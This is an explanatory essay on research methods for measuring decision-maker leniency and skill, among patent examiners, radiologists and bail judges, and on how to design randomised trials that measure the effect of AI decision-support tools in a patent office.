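The third assumption, *monotonicity*, is that a more lenient examiner would grant every case that a stricter one would. Examiners would all have to rank cases in the same order and differ only in their threshold for granting them. In Fischman's terms, two examiners then disagree on the fewest cases that their grant rates allow.

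The table of 500 claimants satisfies this assumption because it has no row for claims that only B would grant. Now let A alone grant 30% of claims and B alone grant 10%, which leaves the gap in grant rates at 20 points. If benefits lower employment by 20 points in the first group and by 70 in the second, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.30\times(-0.20)-0.10\times(-0.70)}{0.30-0.10}=+0.05.$$

Benefits seem to raise employment by five points, although they lower it in both groups. This reversal can happen only if examiners rank many cases in opposite orders and the effects of benefits differ greatly between the groups.

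Examiners have good reasons to rank cases differently. For example, one patent examiner may care more about novelty and another about obviousness. Less skilled examiners also make mistakes that change their rankings. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that skill accounts for about 40% of the variation in leniency among radiologists.

Researchers rarely see two examiners decide the same case, so most tests of monotonicity are indirect. Under monotonicity, two examiners with the same grant rate would grant the same cases, so their applicants should have the same average outcomes. Examiners who are lenient on one kind of case should also be lenient on others. Maestas and colleagues found this pattern for every type of impairment except a miscellaneous group that made up about 4% of claims. A broader test uses the same division to estimate, say, what share of marginal applicants have a certain characteristic.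 An estimate below 0% or above 100% means at least one assumption has failed.

Some courts allow a direct test of strict monotonicity because several judges vote on each case. Sigstad (2026) found that judges on such panels often violate it, but not badly enough to distort leniency estimates much. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain why the method can tolerate some disagreement. With many examiners, the method requires only that, for each case, those who would grant it are more lenient on average than those who would refuse it.

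### Why small caseloads distort the estimate

If two examiners each decide 500 files, their grant rates measure leniency well. But real studies have thousands of examiners, many with few cases. In Feng and Jaravel's patent data, half of all examiners had 19 or fewer new applications in a filing year (2019, online appendices).

Suppose every examiner has five cases and a 50% chance of granting any case. A successful case counts towards its own examiner's grant rate, and the other four average 50%, so the expected rate is $(1+4\times0.5)/5=60\%$. For a failed case, it is 40%. Successful applicants therefore seem to have drawn more lenient examiners, even though all examiners are equally lenient. The examiner's grant rate is meant to serve as an instrument for the applicant's decision, but it includes that decision and so reflects everything about the applicant that influenced it. With 250 cases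 per examiner, the expected rates would be 50.2% and 49.8%, and the problem would nearly vanish.

The standard way to extend the two-examiner formula is *two-stage least squares*. It predicts each decision from the examiner's grant rate and then relates outcomes to the predictions. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb for its bias:

$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{\text{bias of comparing granted with refused cases}}{(1-R^2)\,E[F]}.$$

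$F$ measures how much grant rates vary between examiners relative to what chance would produce, and $E[F]$ is its expected value. An $F$ of 1 means that the rates vary no more than they would by chance. $R^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in decisions that examiners explain, and it is usually close to zero. In the example of the two disability examiners, comparing granted with refused claims overstated the effect by 14 points. With many examiners, about seven points of that error would remain if the expected $F$ were 2, and a little over one point if it were 10.

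The obvious repair is to leave each case out of its own examiner's rate. If examiner $j$ has $n_j$ cases and grants $G_j$ of them, and $x_i$ is 1 when case $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, the rate to use for case $i$ is

$$\hat{p}_{j,-i}=\frac{G_j-x_i}{n_j-1}.$$

Maestas and colleagues used this rate. In the example with five cases each, it averages 50% whether case $i$ succeeds or fails.

Researchers have to compare examiners within offices, which can introduce another bias. They subtract the office's average grant rate from the examiner's, but the office average still includes case $i$. Suppose an office has two of these examiners and ten cases in all. If case $i$ succeeds, the expected office average is 55%, and the examiner looks five points stricter than the office. If it fails, the examiner looks five points more lenient. This bias runs in the opposite direction from the previous one,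 and it matters most when a study compares many small groups, such as patent teams in single years. It should be slight for the disability study, which had about 1,050 control variables but 8,700 examiners with 250 cases each.

The unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator (UJIVE), which Kolesár proposed in 2013, removes the case's own decision from both sides of the subtraction. For each case it estimates the examiner's leniency relative to colleagues, $\hat\ell_{-i}$, from all the other decisions. It then divides as before, with $y_i$ for the outcome:

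$$\hat\beta_{\text{UJIVE}}=\frac{\sum_i \hat\ell_{-i}\,y_i}{\sum_i \hat\ell_{-i}\,x_i}.$$

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tried it on 32,514 startup applications from Farre-Mensa and colleagues' data. One outcome was whether the startup applied for another patent. The table shows how many percentage points a first patent added to the chance of a further application.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
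|---|---|---|
| Comparing granted with refused applications | 23.4 | 0.6 |
| Two-stage least squares, all examiners | 23.2 | 1.6 |
| Original study's measure of leniency | 26.5 | 2.3 |
| UJIVE | 17.3 | 5.5 |

Two-stage least squares gives almost the same estimate as the raw comparison that the design was supposed to improve on, and its small standard error makes that estimate look more reliable than it is. The UJIVE estimate is still clearly positive, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between about 6 and 28 points. The reanalysis covers later patents and citations, so it does not test the better-known results on jobs and sales.

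### Does the patent office assign applications at random?

UJIVE does not help if examiners receive different kinds of cases, and *Patent Examiner Specialization* (Righi and Simcoe, 2018) found that patent examiners do. The patent office divides examiners into *art units*, teams that each cover one area of technology. During the study period, a supervisor in the art unit usually chose the examiner for each application. Some supervisors had told earlier researchers about practices close to random, such as giving the oldest waiting application to whoever finished a case first.

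Righi and Simcoe used 2.7 million patent applications filed between late 2000 and the end of 2012 to test whether applications in the same narrow technology subclass went to the same examiners more often than chance would explain. If matching were random, about 1% of their tests should have rejected random matching at the 1% level, but 27.5% did. The rate was 59% in chemicals and materials but only 2% in computer architecture and software. Even within a subclass, applications with similar wording were more likely to share an examiner.

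This matters because more specialised examiners also granted fewer patents. One examiner might get most of a team's battery applications and refuse many because the field is crowded. If battery startups also grow slowly for unrelated reasons, the refusals would look like the cause in a leniency study. However, Righi and Simcoe found little sign that supervisors sent the broadest or most valuable applications to particular examiners, and they say their results do not invalidate every study of this kind.

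Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams, who pioneered the approach for patents, accept that formal tests of random assignment usually fail. In a reply on Written Description, a patent law blog, they argue that the method does not require strict randomness, only that applications be sorted in ways unrelated to the outcome under study. They add that researchers should test this in each new sample. This defence is sound, but it means that the success of one patent study does not show that the method will be valid in the next.

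A common remedy is to compare only applications from the same technology subclass and period. Righi and Simcoe recommend this but warn that it is incomplete. Few examiners handle enough applications in one subclass and year to yield a reliable grant rate, and a rate calculated across all their subclasses still reflects the technologies they receive. Classifications can also change during examination, as the subclass did for nearly 70% of granted patents, so researchers need the original one.

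Feng and Jaravel looked for art units that assign applications by the last digit of the serial number, which has nothing to do with an invention's merits. If a unit ignores the digit, about a tenth of each examiner's applications should end in each one. With $n_{dj}$ for the number of examiner $j$'s applications that end in digit $d$, they calculated

$$\chi^2=\sum_j\sum_{d=0}^{9}\frac{(n_{dj}-n_j/10)^2}{n_j/10}$$

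for each unit and year. An examiner with 40 applications, half ending in 3 and half in 7, would add 160 to this total, compared with about 9 if digits played no role. Of 710 art units, 249 showed clear use of last digits in at least one year. The test cannot prove that digits decided every assignment. But when the researchers split the data at random, an examiner's digits in one half closely predicted those in the other.

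Most of their results held up in these units. The typical difference that examiners made to a patent's citations was 21% of the average, compared with 24% in the full sample. The difference for purchases by firms that make their money by licensing patents and suing over them fell more, from 63% to 40%, though it was still large. Feng and Jaravel also used the fact that examiners who have just closed several cases are more likely to get the next one, and reached similar conclusions. Their study concerns how examiners shape the patents they grant, so it supports near-random assignment in these units but doesn't establish whether grant rates are a valid instrument elsewhere.

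These remedies were designed for the assignment system that the patent office replaced in October 2020. The software that now matches ordinary patent applications to examiners also accounts for the size of each examiner's docket and the backlog in each field, according to the USPTO's *Routing and Docketing of Applications* (2022). Written Description added a warning in 2022 that assignment is unlikely to be nearly random under the new system. That may be too pessimistic, since two equally qualified examiners could still receive different applications because one happened to have a shorter queue. But researchers would have to show that this happens often enough, and they cannot use data from the old system to study the patent office's AI tools, because the office introduced the first one in 2021.

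## Can skill be told apart from strictness?

Random assignment can show that one examiner refuses more applications than a colleague with comparable files. The stricter examiner may have less tolerance for doubtful applications, or may be worse at recognising which ones are doubtful. An AI tool that makes examiners refuse more applications raises the same problem, because they will catch more bad ones even if their judgement has not improved.

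### Two rates and a curve

Suppose a patent examiner receives 1,000 applications, of which 200 don't deserve a patent. Working alone, the examiner refuses 150 of those 200 and 80 of the 800 good ones. If a refusal counts as a "positive" result, the *true positive rate* is the share of bad applications refused, here 75%, and the *false positive rate* is the share of good applications refused, here 10%. The 50 wrongful grants and 80 wrongful refusals make 130 errors. Now the examiner tries two AI tools.

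| | Bad ones refused (of 200) | Good ones refused (of 800) | True positive rate | False positive rate | All refusals | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 150 | 80 | 75% | 10% | 230 | 130 |
| With tool A | 170 | 144 | 85% | 18% | 314 | 174 |
| With tool B | 170 | 56 | 85% | 7% | 226 | 86 |

With either tool, the examiner catches 20 more bad applications. But the examiner refuses 64 more good applications with tool A and 24 fewer with tool B.

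To see why only tool B improves judgement, suppose the examiner ranks all the applications from most to least doubtful and refuses everything above some cutoff. Both rates are zero if the examiner refuses nothing and 100% if the examiner refuses everything. Moving the cutoff to refuse more applications raises both rates and traces a line called the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. Someone who ranks applications at random gets a straight diagonal, because good and bad applications are equally likely to fall above the cutoff. The better the ranking, the further the curve rises above the diagonal. A change in strictness therefore moves an examiner along the same curve, while a change in skill moves the examiner to a different one.

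Tool B must have put the examiner on a better curve, because no change of cutoff can raise one rate and lower the other. Tool A is harder to judge, since both rates rose. A standard way to check is to assume that examiners' impressions of doubtfulness follow one bell curve for good applications and another of the same width for bad ones. The distance between the two centres then measures skill:

$$d' = z(\text{true positive rate}) - z(\text{false positive rate}),$$

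where $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. The distance is 1.96 for the examiner alone, 1.95 with tool A and 2.51 with tool B. On this assumption, the examiner could have got tool A's results without any software, simply by refusing more readily.

Tool A prevents 20 wrongful grants and causes 64 wrongful refusals, so it would be an improvement only if a wrongful grant is more than 3.2 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. But an office that believed this could just tell its examiners to be stricter. Tool B reduces errors by a third, yet this would barely show up in the office's statistics because total refusals only fall from 230 to 226.

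An evaluator who has reference labels for a random sample of grants and refusals can calculate both rates directly. But labels are expensive, and sometimes the truth becomes known after only one of the two decisions.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) shows how to compare skill when only one kind of error is visible. It uses 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration between 1999 and 2015. X-rays usually went to whichever radiologist was on call, so assignment was close to random within a place and time.

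Doctors give antibiotics to patients they diagnose with pneumonia, and afterwards it is often impossible to tell whether those patients had the disease. Patients who go home with undiagnosed pneumonia tend to get worse and come back. The researchers counted a miss when a patient without an initial diagnosis received one within the next ten days. They could therefore see false negatives but not false positives, another case of selective labels.

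Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 randomly assigned X-rays. The first diagnoses pneumonia in 70 patients and misses 20 cases. The second diagnoses it in 90 and misses 25. Nobody knows how many patients in each group had pneumonia, but random assignment makes the number about the same, say $S$. The first radiologist correctly diagnosed $S-20$ patients and the second $S-25$. The second found five fewer real cases while making 20 more diagnoses, and so must have made 25 more false ones. Whatever the value of $S$, the second radiologist has a lower true positive rate and a higher false positive rate.

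More generally, if two radiologists are equally skilled, each extra diagnosis by the more cautious one can prevent at most one miss and cannot cause any. With $P$ for the share of patients a radiologist diagnoses and $M$ for the share who leave with undiagnosed pneumonia, equal skill requires

$$-1 \;\le\; \frac{M_A-M_B}{P_A-P_B} \;\le\; 0.$$

If the ratio is above zero, the radiologist who diagnoses more is less skilled. If it is below −1, the one who diagnoses less is less skilled, because the drop in diagnoses is too small to account for all the extra misses. If it is between −1 and zero, the two could be equally skilled.

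Across the 3,199 radiologists in the main sample, the ratio was about +0.29, meaning that radiologists who made 100 more diagnoses than their colleagues, on the same number of comparable patients, also missed about 29 more cases. If radiologists had differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer cases. Individual radiologists varied widely. Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise their chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving them from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise their chance of a missed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%.

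An ordinary leniency design would have wrongly implied here that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to return with it. The data nevertheless passed the usual informal tests of monotonicity, so researchers who rely on those tests alone may not notice that examiners differ in skill.

Chan and colleagues argue that less skilled radiologists diagnose more because the two possible errors are not equally harmful. Missing pneumonia can be fatal, while unnecessary antibiotics usually do less harm, so a radiologist who is unsure has good reason to diagnose it. In their model, the average radiologist treats a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false diagnosis, and so diagnoses any patient whose chance of pneumonia seems to be above $1/(1+6.71)$, or 13%. A radiologist with less precise information has to diagnose more patients to guard against misses, and still misses more cases.

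The model measures skill as the correlation between a radiologist's reading and the patient's true condition. The average is 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. If every radiologist had average skill, the variation in diagnosis rates would shrink by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. If they instead all agreed on how bad a miss is relative to a false positive, the variation in diagnosis rates would shrink by 29%, and the variation in miss rates would hardly change. These reductions come from separate simulations, so they need not add up to 100%.

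Differences in skill and differences in strictness need different remedies. In the simulations, imposing one cutoff on all radiologists made outcomes worse, because less skilled radiologists could no longer compensate by being more cautious. Raising the skill of the weakest quarter to the 25th percentile reduced both kinds of error. An AI tool that only pulled examiners towards a common refusal rate would resemble the single cutoff. It could do harm wherever one kind of error is much worse than the other and examiners have adjusted for their own weaknesses.

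### How far to trust the estimates

The ranking of radiologists depends on patients being assigned at random. If some radiologists received sicker patients, they would diagnose more and miss more, even with ordinary skill. The researchers checked 77 characteristics of patients and their X-ray orders, which strongly predicted who received a diagnosis but barely predicted which radiologist read the X-ray. Radiologists with high diagnosis rates got slightly riskier patients. But in the 44 of 104 hospital groups where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists, this imbalance nearly disappeared, and the ratio rose to 0.34. Uneven assignment is therefore unlikely to explain why radiologists who diagnose more also miss more.

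The count of misses is also imperfect, because some patients may have gone to a private hospital when they got worse, and others may have developed pneumonia only after the first visit. The main results held when the researchers included only patients who relied heavily on the veterans' system, and when they counted only misses serious enough to require a hospital stay.

The percentages need stronger assumptions than the ranking. The model assumes that information follows a bell curve, as in the calculation for tools A and B, and that radiologists know how skilled they are. In this model, a radiologist who overrates their own readings would look like one who cares less about missing pneumonia. "Skill" seems to include effort and clear communication as well as talent, since the better radiologists spent longer on their reports and wrote shorter ones. The evidence that radiologists differ in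 skill is therefore stronger than the estimate that skill explains 39% of the variation in their diagnosis rates.

Chan and colleagues say the approach could work wherever cases arrive almost at random, the decision is meant to match some fact, and that fact can be observed after at least one of the possible decisions. Bail fits fairly well, since courts can see whether a released defendant returns. Later events seldom show whether a decision about a patent or disability benefits was right, so evaluators in those fields will usually need reference labels.

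### Bail judges and an algorithm

Another way to test for weak judgement is to see whether an algorithm could do better with the same kind of information. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) did this for bail. They trained a model to predict what defendants would do if released, then simulated a policy of jailing those with the highest predicted risk.

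Random assignment of defendants to judges lets researchers compare an algorithm with a judge at the same release rate, even though nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 miss court. A stricter judge releases 70 of 100 comparable defendants, and 10 miss court. Researchers can use the algorithm to choose 10 more people to jail from the lenient judge's 80. Because they know how all 80 behaved, they can count how many of the 12 missed court dates this would have prevented. If it would have prevented 5, then 7 remain among 70 released defendants, compared with the stricter judge's 10. Both groups have 70 released defendants, so strictness cannot explain the difference.

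In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. As Chan and colleagues note, the study also found that when lenient judges release more people than strict ones, crime rises by about as much as if the lenient judges had picked the extra defendants at random. If so, judges have trouble ranking the defendants they disagree about.

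However, a judge who departs from the algorithm may have a different aim. A judge might worry mostly about violent crime or racial inequality, while the algorithm predicts something broader. Kleinberg and colleagues answer that every category of crime fell in their simulations, including violent crime, and that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. Their answer covers aims that researchers can measure, but it doesn't rule out that a judge might release a risky defendant because the defendant's family has no other income.

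### Aims that the data do not record

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, accepts much of this objection. If judges may care about everything in a defendant's file for its own sake, and may also know things the file leaves out, some combination of aims and private knowledge can justify almost any pattern of decisions, so data alone cannot reveal a mistake. To identify mistakes, researchers have to assume that some recorded facts, such as a history of missed court dates, matter to the judge only because they help predict what the defendant will do.

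With that assumption, a test becomes possible. Take defendants of the same race and age group, and let the judge have any attitude at all towards race and age. A judge who predicts well will release those whose risk seems to be below some limit and jail those above it. The judge may use private impressions from the courtroom to estimate the risk. But every released group must then have an average failure rate at or below the limit, and every jailed group must have one at or above it. If $R_g$ is the failure rate among released defendants with record $g$, and $\bar{J}_h$ is the highest possible failure rate among jailed defendants with record $h$, good prediction requires

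$$\max_g R_g \;\le\; \min_h \bar{J}_h.$$

More lenient judges' decisions can be used to put an upper bound on how many of the defendants a stricter judge jails would have missed court. Suppose a lenient judge sees 100 defendants with short records and releases 95, of whom five miss court. Even if the five in jail would also have missed court, no more than ten of 100 such defendants are likely to do so when released. A stricter judge with 100 comparable defendants releases 60, and two of them miss court. At most eight of the 40 in jail, or 20%, would have done the same. If the stricter judge also releases defendants of the same race and age with long records, and 35% of those miss court, the judge is jailing lower-risk defendants while releasing higher-risk ones. Jailing a few of the defendants with long records and releasing the same number with short records would reduce missed court dates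 without putting more people in jail.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, give detailed results for the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013. Each judge heard at least 5,000 cases. Rambachan and Ludwig varied their assumptions about what judges could care about for its own sake.

| What the judge may care about | Judges who fail the test (of 25) |
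|---|---|
| No recorded characteristic | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

Rambachan summarises this as at least 20% of judges making systematic prediction mistakes. That means at least five of the 25 busiest judges, who may not be typical of the city's others. The figures include a correction for the number of tests, since a few of 25 judges would look bad by chance. Without that correction, about half fail. Passing the test doesn't show that a judge is skilled, though. The method allows for any private information that could explain a judge's choices, so a mediocre judge can easily pass.

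The judges who failed treated defendants with very low and very high predicted risk too much alike. The clearest mistakes all concerned the safest fifth and the riskiest fifth of defendants, and no judge failed when the researchers tested only the cases in between. When the researchers counted a new arrest as well as a missed court date, at least 64% of judges failed. When they allowed for judges weighing missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime separately, at least 20% failed, the same minimum as before.

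These checks make it harder to explain the results by judges' other aims, but they don't rule out that explanation. For example, a defendant who looks after small children alone may find it harder to get to court, and the childcare also gives the judge a reason to avoid jail. If such defendants are common among those with long records, a merciful judge will look like one who cannot predict who will miss court. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that unrecorded circumstances like this could undermine their conclusion. A judge might also jail people with long records because they seem to deserve it, which would break the assumption that a record matters only for prediction.

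How serious the gap is depends on what the law allows judges to consider. Rambachan points out that researchers can base the assumption on legal or social limits on what should influence a decision. A judge who goes outside those limits may predict well but is still not applying the rules. This reply is more convincing where the rules are narrow. A patent examiner should not grant a weak application because the inventor needs the money, but a judge in a bail hearing can give some weight to compassion.

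The assumptions also determine how much a study can reveal. Chan and colleagues assume that each radiologist weighs the two errors in the same way for every patient, which lets them estimate each radiologist's skill. Rambachan allows for far more variation in judges' aims and private knowledge, but can find only whether a judge makes systematic mistakes and roughly where they occur. New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so the share of judges who make such mistakes may have changed since.

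Knowing where the mistakes occur can help an agency decide where to use a tool. In a 2022 draft, Rambachan simulated handing an algorithm only the very low-risk and very high-risk cases of judges who had failed the test. On a combined measure of missed court dates and detention, the results were never worse than the judges' own and up to 20% better. Handing over all of those judges' cases could make results up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight detention received. In both simulations, the algorithm's decisions were final, but real judges can overrule it.

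## How can random case assignment be used to measure an AI tool's effect?

Only a trial with real examiners can show how they respond to an AI tool, including when they overrule it. Random case assignment gives examiners comparable files, but the examiners who have the tool may still differ from those who don't. To isolate the tool's effect, an office must also vary access independently of who the examiners are, preferably by lottery.

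### Why access must be random too

Suppose an office assigns files by rotation and lets examiners choose whether to use a new tool. Before the tool arrived, the examiners who later volunteered to use it made errors in 15% of their files, and the others in 22%. A year later, the volunteers' error rate is 14% and the others' is still 22%. Seven points of that eight-point gap already existed, so the gap overstates the tool's benefit. Rotation made the two groups' files comparable, but the examiners chose which group they were in.

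Now suppose the office draws lots for access, but supervisors choose who gets each file and send more of the hard ones to examiners with the tool. Without it, examiners err on 10% of ordinary files and 40% of hard ones. The tool cuts both rates by a fifth, to 8% and 32%. If hard files make up 20% of the caseload for examiners without the tool and 40% for examiners with it, their overall error rates are

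$$0.8\times10\%+0.2\times40\%=16\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6\times8\%+0.4\times32\%=17.6\%.$$

The tool appears to cause errors, even though it prevents a fifth of them on every kind of file. Choosing at random which examiners get the tool balances their existing specialities on average, but supervisors can still react to the result by changing which files they give each examiner. Assigning cases at random during the trial prevents this.

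Because the USPTO's software now matches applications to examiners, the office would have to introduce random assignment for a trial. The software could list several qualified examiners and pick one at random.

Researchers should also select the files they will check at the time of assignment, rather than from the files examiners have finished. Examiners who work faster with the tool may reach more of their difficult files before the trial ends. A sample of finished files would then contain a larger share of difficult files for the group with the tool.

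### Four ways to vary access

| What the office randomises | How it works |
|---|---|
| Cases | Each examiner has the tool for some files but not others |
| Examiners | Half of the examiners have the tool for all their files |
| Offices, in stages | Every office gets the tool, but a lottery decides when |
| Encouragement | Everyone may use the tool, but only half get extra training or reminders |

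*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions from January 2023 to June 2026. Among them, 69% randomised decision-makers, 19% randomised individual decisions and 4% randomised whole groups of decision-makers. Three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used invented cases. Field trials are also scarce in research on judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most studies of judges using risk scores were either laboratory experiments or observational studies, which typically compared decisions before and after a court adopted the score.

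Randomising by case gives precise results because each examiner serves as their own comparison. A careless examiner makes extra errors both with and without the tool, so those errors largely cancel out. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that used this approach in Switzerland, where placement officers assign refugees to cantons. The trial covered 2,000 cases from 2020 to 2023. For half of the cases, an algorithm recommended the canton that best served predicted employment across all of them. For the rest, the system recommended a random canton. Officers made the final choice without knowing which kind of recommendation they saw, so they had no reason to treat the two groups differently.

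Each group also had its own copy of the cantons' quotas. If the groups had shared quotas, a refugee in the algorithm's group might have taken a place from someone in the comparison group, and that person's loss would have inflated the measured effect. Over three years, adults in the comparison group worked in 22.3% of months, and the algorithm's recommendations raised this by 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 4.3 points.

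A patent office could use the same blinding to test a search tool. Examiners would get a ranked list of documents for every application, with the new software ranking the list for half of the applications and the old search engine for the rest. This would compare two search methods rather than AI with no AI. A tool that drafts text or explains a recommendation would be much harder to disguise.

Randomising examiners comes closer to what an office does when it adopts a tool, because the examiners who get it can build their whole routine around it. The randomisation should be done within each team and pay grade, so that neither group ends up with most of the senior staff. One weakness is that examiners with the tool may pass useful search results to colleagues without it, which helps the comparison group and shrinks the measured effect.

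Randomising whole offices prevents most of this sharing. Introducing the tool in stages also suits an agency that wants everyone to have it eventually. But assigning cases randomly within each office doesn't make caseloads comparable between offices, since one may examine batteries and another software. Choosing offices at random balances these differences poorly when there are only a few offices.

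Staged trials can also give a wrong estimate if the tool's effect grows with practice. Suppose one office gets the tool in January and another in July. In the second half of the year, accuracy rises by two points in the July office because it has just got the tool, and by three in the January office because its examiners are still learning to use it. Using the January office as the comparison gives an effect of minus one point, although the tool helped both offices. Researchers avoid this by comparing offices that have the tool only with offices that don't have it yet.

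Encouragement is useful when an agency cannot withhold a tool, as at the USPTO, where AI search is now mandatory. The office could still randomly choose which examiners to train in the newer search features. But if training raises use of a feature from 40% to 60% of files, it affects only one file in five, so the difference between the groups would be a fifth as large as in a trial that compared full use with none. Researchers would need about 25 times as many examiners to measure it equally well.

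### When one case affects the next

Randomising by case works only if seeing the tool's output in one file doesn't change how an examiner handles other files. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt that this condition holds, partly because people like to decide consistently. An examiner who sees AI recommendations in half of their files may ignore them and keep to one routine, but may come to rely on them if they appear in every file. The trial would then measure the effect of providing the tool in half of the files, while the office wants to know the effect of providing it in all of them.

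In one of their models, an examiner who disagrees with a recommendation follows it with probability $b+as$. Here $s$ is the share of earlier files in which the examiner saw a recommendation, $b$ is the examiner's initial willingness to follow one, and $a$ is how much exposure adds. Let $d$ be how much more often the tool recommends refusal than the examiner would refuse alone. The tool then changes the examiner's refusal rate by

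$$d\,(b+as).$$

Suppose $d$ is 10 percentage points, $b$ is 0.3 and $a$ is 0.6. When researchers randomise by case, $s$ is about one half, and refusals rise by $10\times(0.3+0.6\times0.5)=6$ points. When examiners have the tool for every file, $s$ is 1 and refusals rise by $10\times(0.3+0.6\times1)=9$ points. In general, the rise measured by randomising cases is $ad/2$ smaller than the rise when examiners always have the tool. This gap is larger when exposure matters more and when the tool disagrees more with the examiner.

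The trial can also overstate the tool's effect. If examiners have time to follow up only so many warnings, they may take each one less seriously as the number grows. Randomising by case halves the number of warnings, so examiners may respond to each one more readily than they would after a full launch.

Raji and Liu's formulas concern the decisions examiners make, while Wang and Baiocchi work out the effect on accuracy. Suppose a case has two possible answers, the tool is right 90% of the time, and exposure makes examiners more likely to agree with both good and bad advice. Constant exposure makes them 20 points more likely to agree with the tool, and exposure in half of their files makes them 10 points more likely. Switching to the tool's answer corrects an error nine times in ten and causes one the tenth time, so each switch adds 0.8 correct decisions on average. A trial that randomises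 by case therefore misses $10\times0.8=8$ points of improvement in accuracy.

How often such effects occur is uncertain, and Raji and Liu call their contribution primarily theoretical. They ran simulations with data from a Wisconsin bail trial in which one judge saw a risk score only in even-numbered cases. When they assumed that judges ignore a score unless they see it in at least 60% of cases, the estimated effect changed up to tenfold for one group of defendants and hardly at all for another. The trial's researchers had found no sign that one case affected the next. But they tested this by shuffling the order of cases with and without a score, which could not show whether the judge responded to how often the score appeared overall.

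A large office could test directly whether how often examiners have the tool changes how they respond to it. It could give some examiners the tool in every file, some in half of their files and some in none, and then compare how the first two groups respond to it.

Avoiding this bias usually makes the results less precise. In one set of simulations, Wang and Baiocchi compared randomising by case with a design that switches examiners' access on or off at staggered times. The staggered design came closer to the true effect once a trial had about 175 examiners if exposure strongly increased reliance on the tool, but only with about 3,700 if exposure mattered little. Randomising by case is therefore reasonable for a small, short trial, especially a blinded one, but randomising examiners is usually better for a tool they will use every day for years.

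### Separating access from use

With accuracy measured against reference labels from independent re-examination, researchers can estimate the effect of access with

$$Y_{ijot}=\beta A_{jt}+\alpha_j+\gamma_{ot}+\varepsilon_{ijot}.$$

$Y_{ijot}$ is 1 if examiner $j$ in office $o$ decides case $i$ correctly in period $t$, and 0 otherwise. $A_{jt}$ is 1 if the examiner has access to the tool in that period, and 0 otherwise. The examiner effect $\alpha_j$ is the examiner's usual accuracy. The office-by-period effect $\gamma_{ot}$ covers anything that affects the whole office in that period, such as a new rule. The last term covers everything else. The coefficient $\beta$ is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the quantity of interest.

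Suppose accuracy in one office rises from 78% to 84% among examiners who get the tool, and from 81% to 83% among the others. The examiner effects account for the three-point difference at the start, and the office-by-period effects account for the two-point rise among examiners without the tool. This leaves $\beta=6-2=4$ points.

When cases are random only within an office and period, researchers need to include office-by-period effects. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues include the equivalent for patents because applications are randomly assigned only among the examiners working in an art unit at the time. But if a whole office gets the tool at once, these effects absorb the tool's effect, so researchers need separate office and period effects instead. Researchers can include examiner effects only if at least some examiners' access to the tool changes over time. If all the data come from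 after a single lottery, researchers leave examiner effects out and rely on the lottery to balance the groups.

How to calculate the margin of error also depends on whether cases or examiners are randomised. In leniency studies, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues often treat every case as a separate random draw, because each case is randomly assigned to an examiner. A trial that randomises examiners makes only one draw per examiner, so treating an examiner's 25 files as 25 separate draws would make the result look more certain than it is.

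Access differs from use because examiners may ignore a tool they have. To find the effect of use, researchers divide one gap by another, as in a leniency design:

$$\text{effect of use}=\frac{\text{intention-to-treat effect}}{\text{use with access}-\text{use without access}}.$$

If access raises accuracy by three points, and examiners with access consult the tool in 60% of files while the others cannot use it, the effect of use is $3/0.6=5$ points. This estimate applies to the files in which access led an examiner to consult the tool. In the Swiss trial, randomisation raised by 88 points the share of refugees placed in the canton the algorithm recommended. Bansak and colleagues report a gain of 2.2 points from the recommendation and $2.2/0.88=2.5$ points from the placement itself.

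An agency deciding whether to introduce a tool needs to know the effect of access, called the intention-to-treat effect, since it can't assume that every examiner will use the tool. The effect of use helps a developer decide whether to improve the tool or persuade more examiners to try it. Estimating the effect of use requires the exclusion assumption, which here means that access changes accuracy only in the files where the examiner consults the tool. The assumption fails if examiners learn a better search method from the tool and apply it to files where they don't consult it, or if they read every file less carefully because help is available. The intention-to-treat effect includes these consequences and doesn't need the assumption.

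### A trial with 400 patent examiners

Randomised trials are possible inside a patent office. *Closing the Gender Gap in Patenting* analyses a USPTO trial that tested extra help for applicants without a lawyer. A good AI tool to test this way would be the software the office plans to pilot for summarising inventions and matching claims to prior art, because most examiners don't have it yet.

Suppose 400 examiners take part, and a lottery within each team and grade gives half of them access to the AI tool. The office assigns new applications at random among qualified examiners and keeps quotas the same for both groups. For each examiner, researchers choose 25 applications at random as they arrive. Independent reviewers, who don't know which group an application came from, check the examiner's first letter accepting or rejecting the claims, because the final decision could take years.

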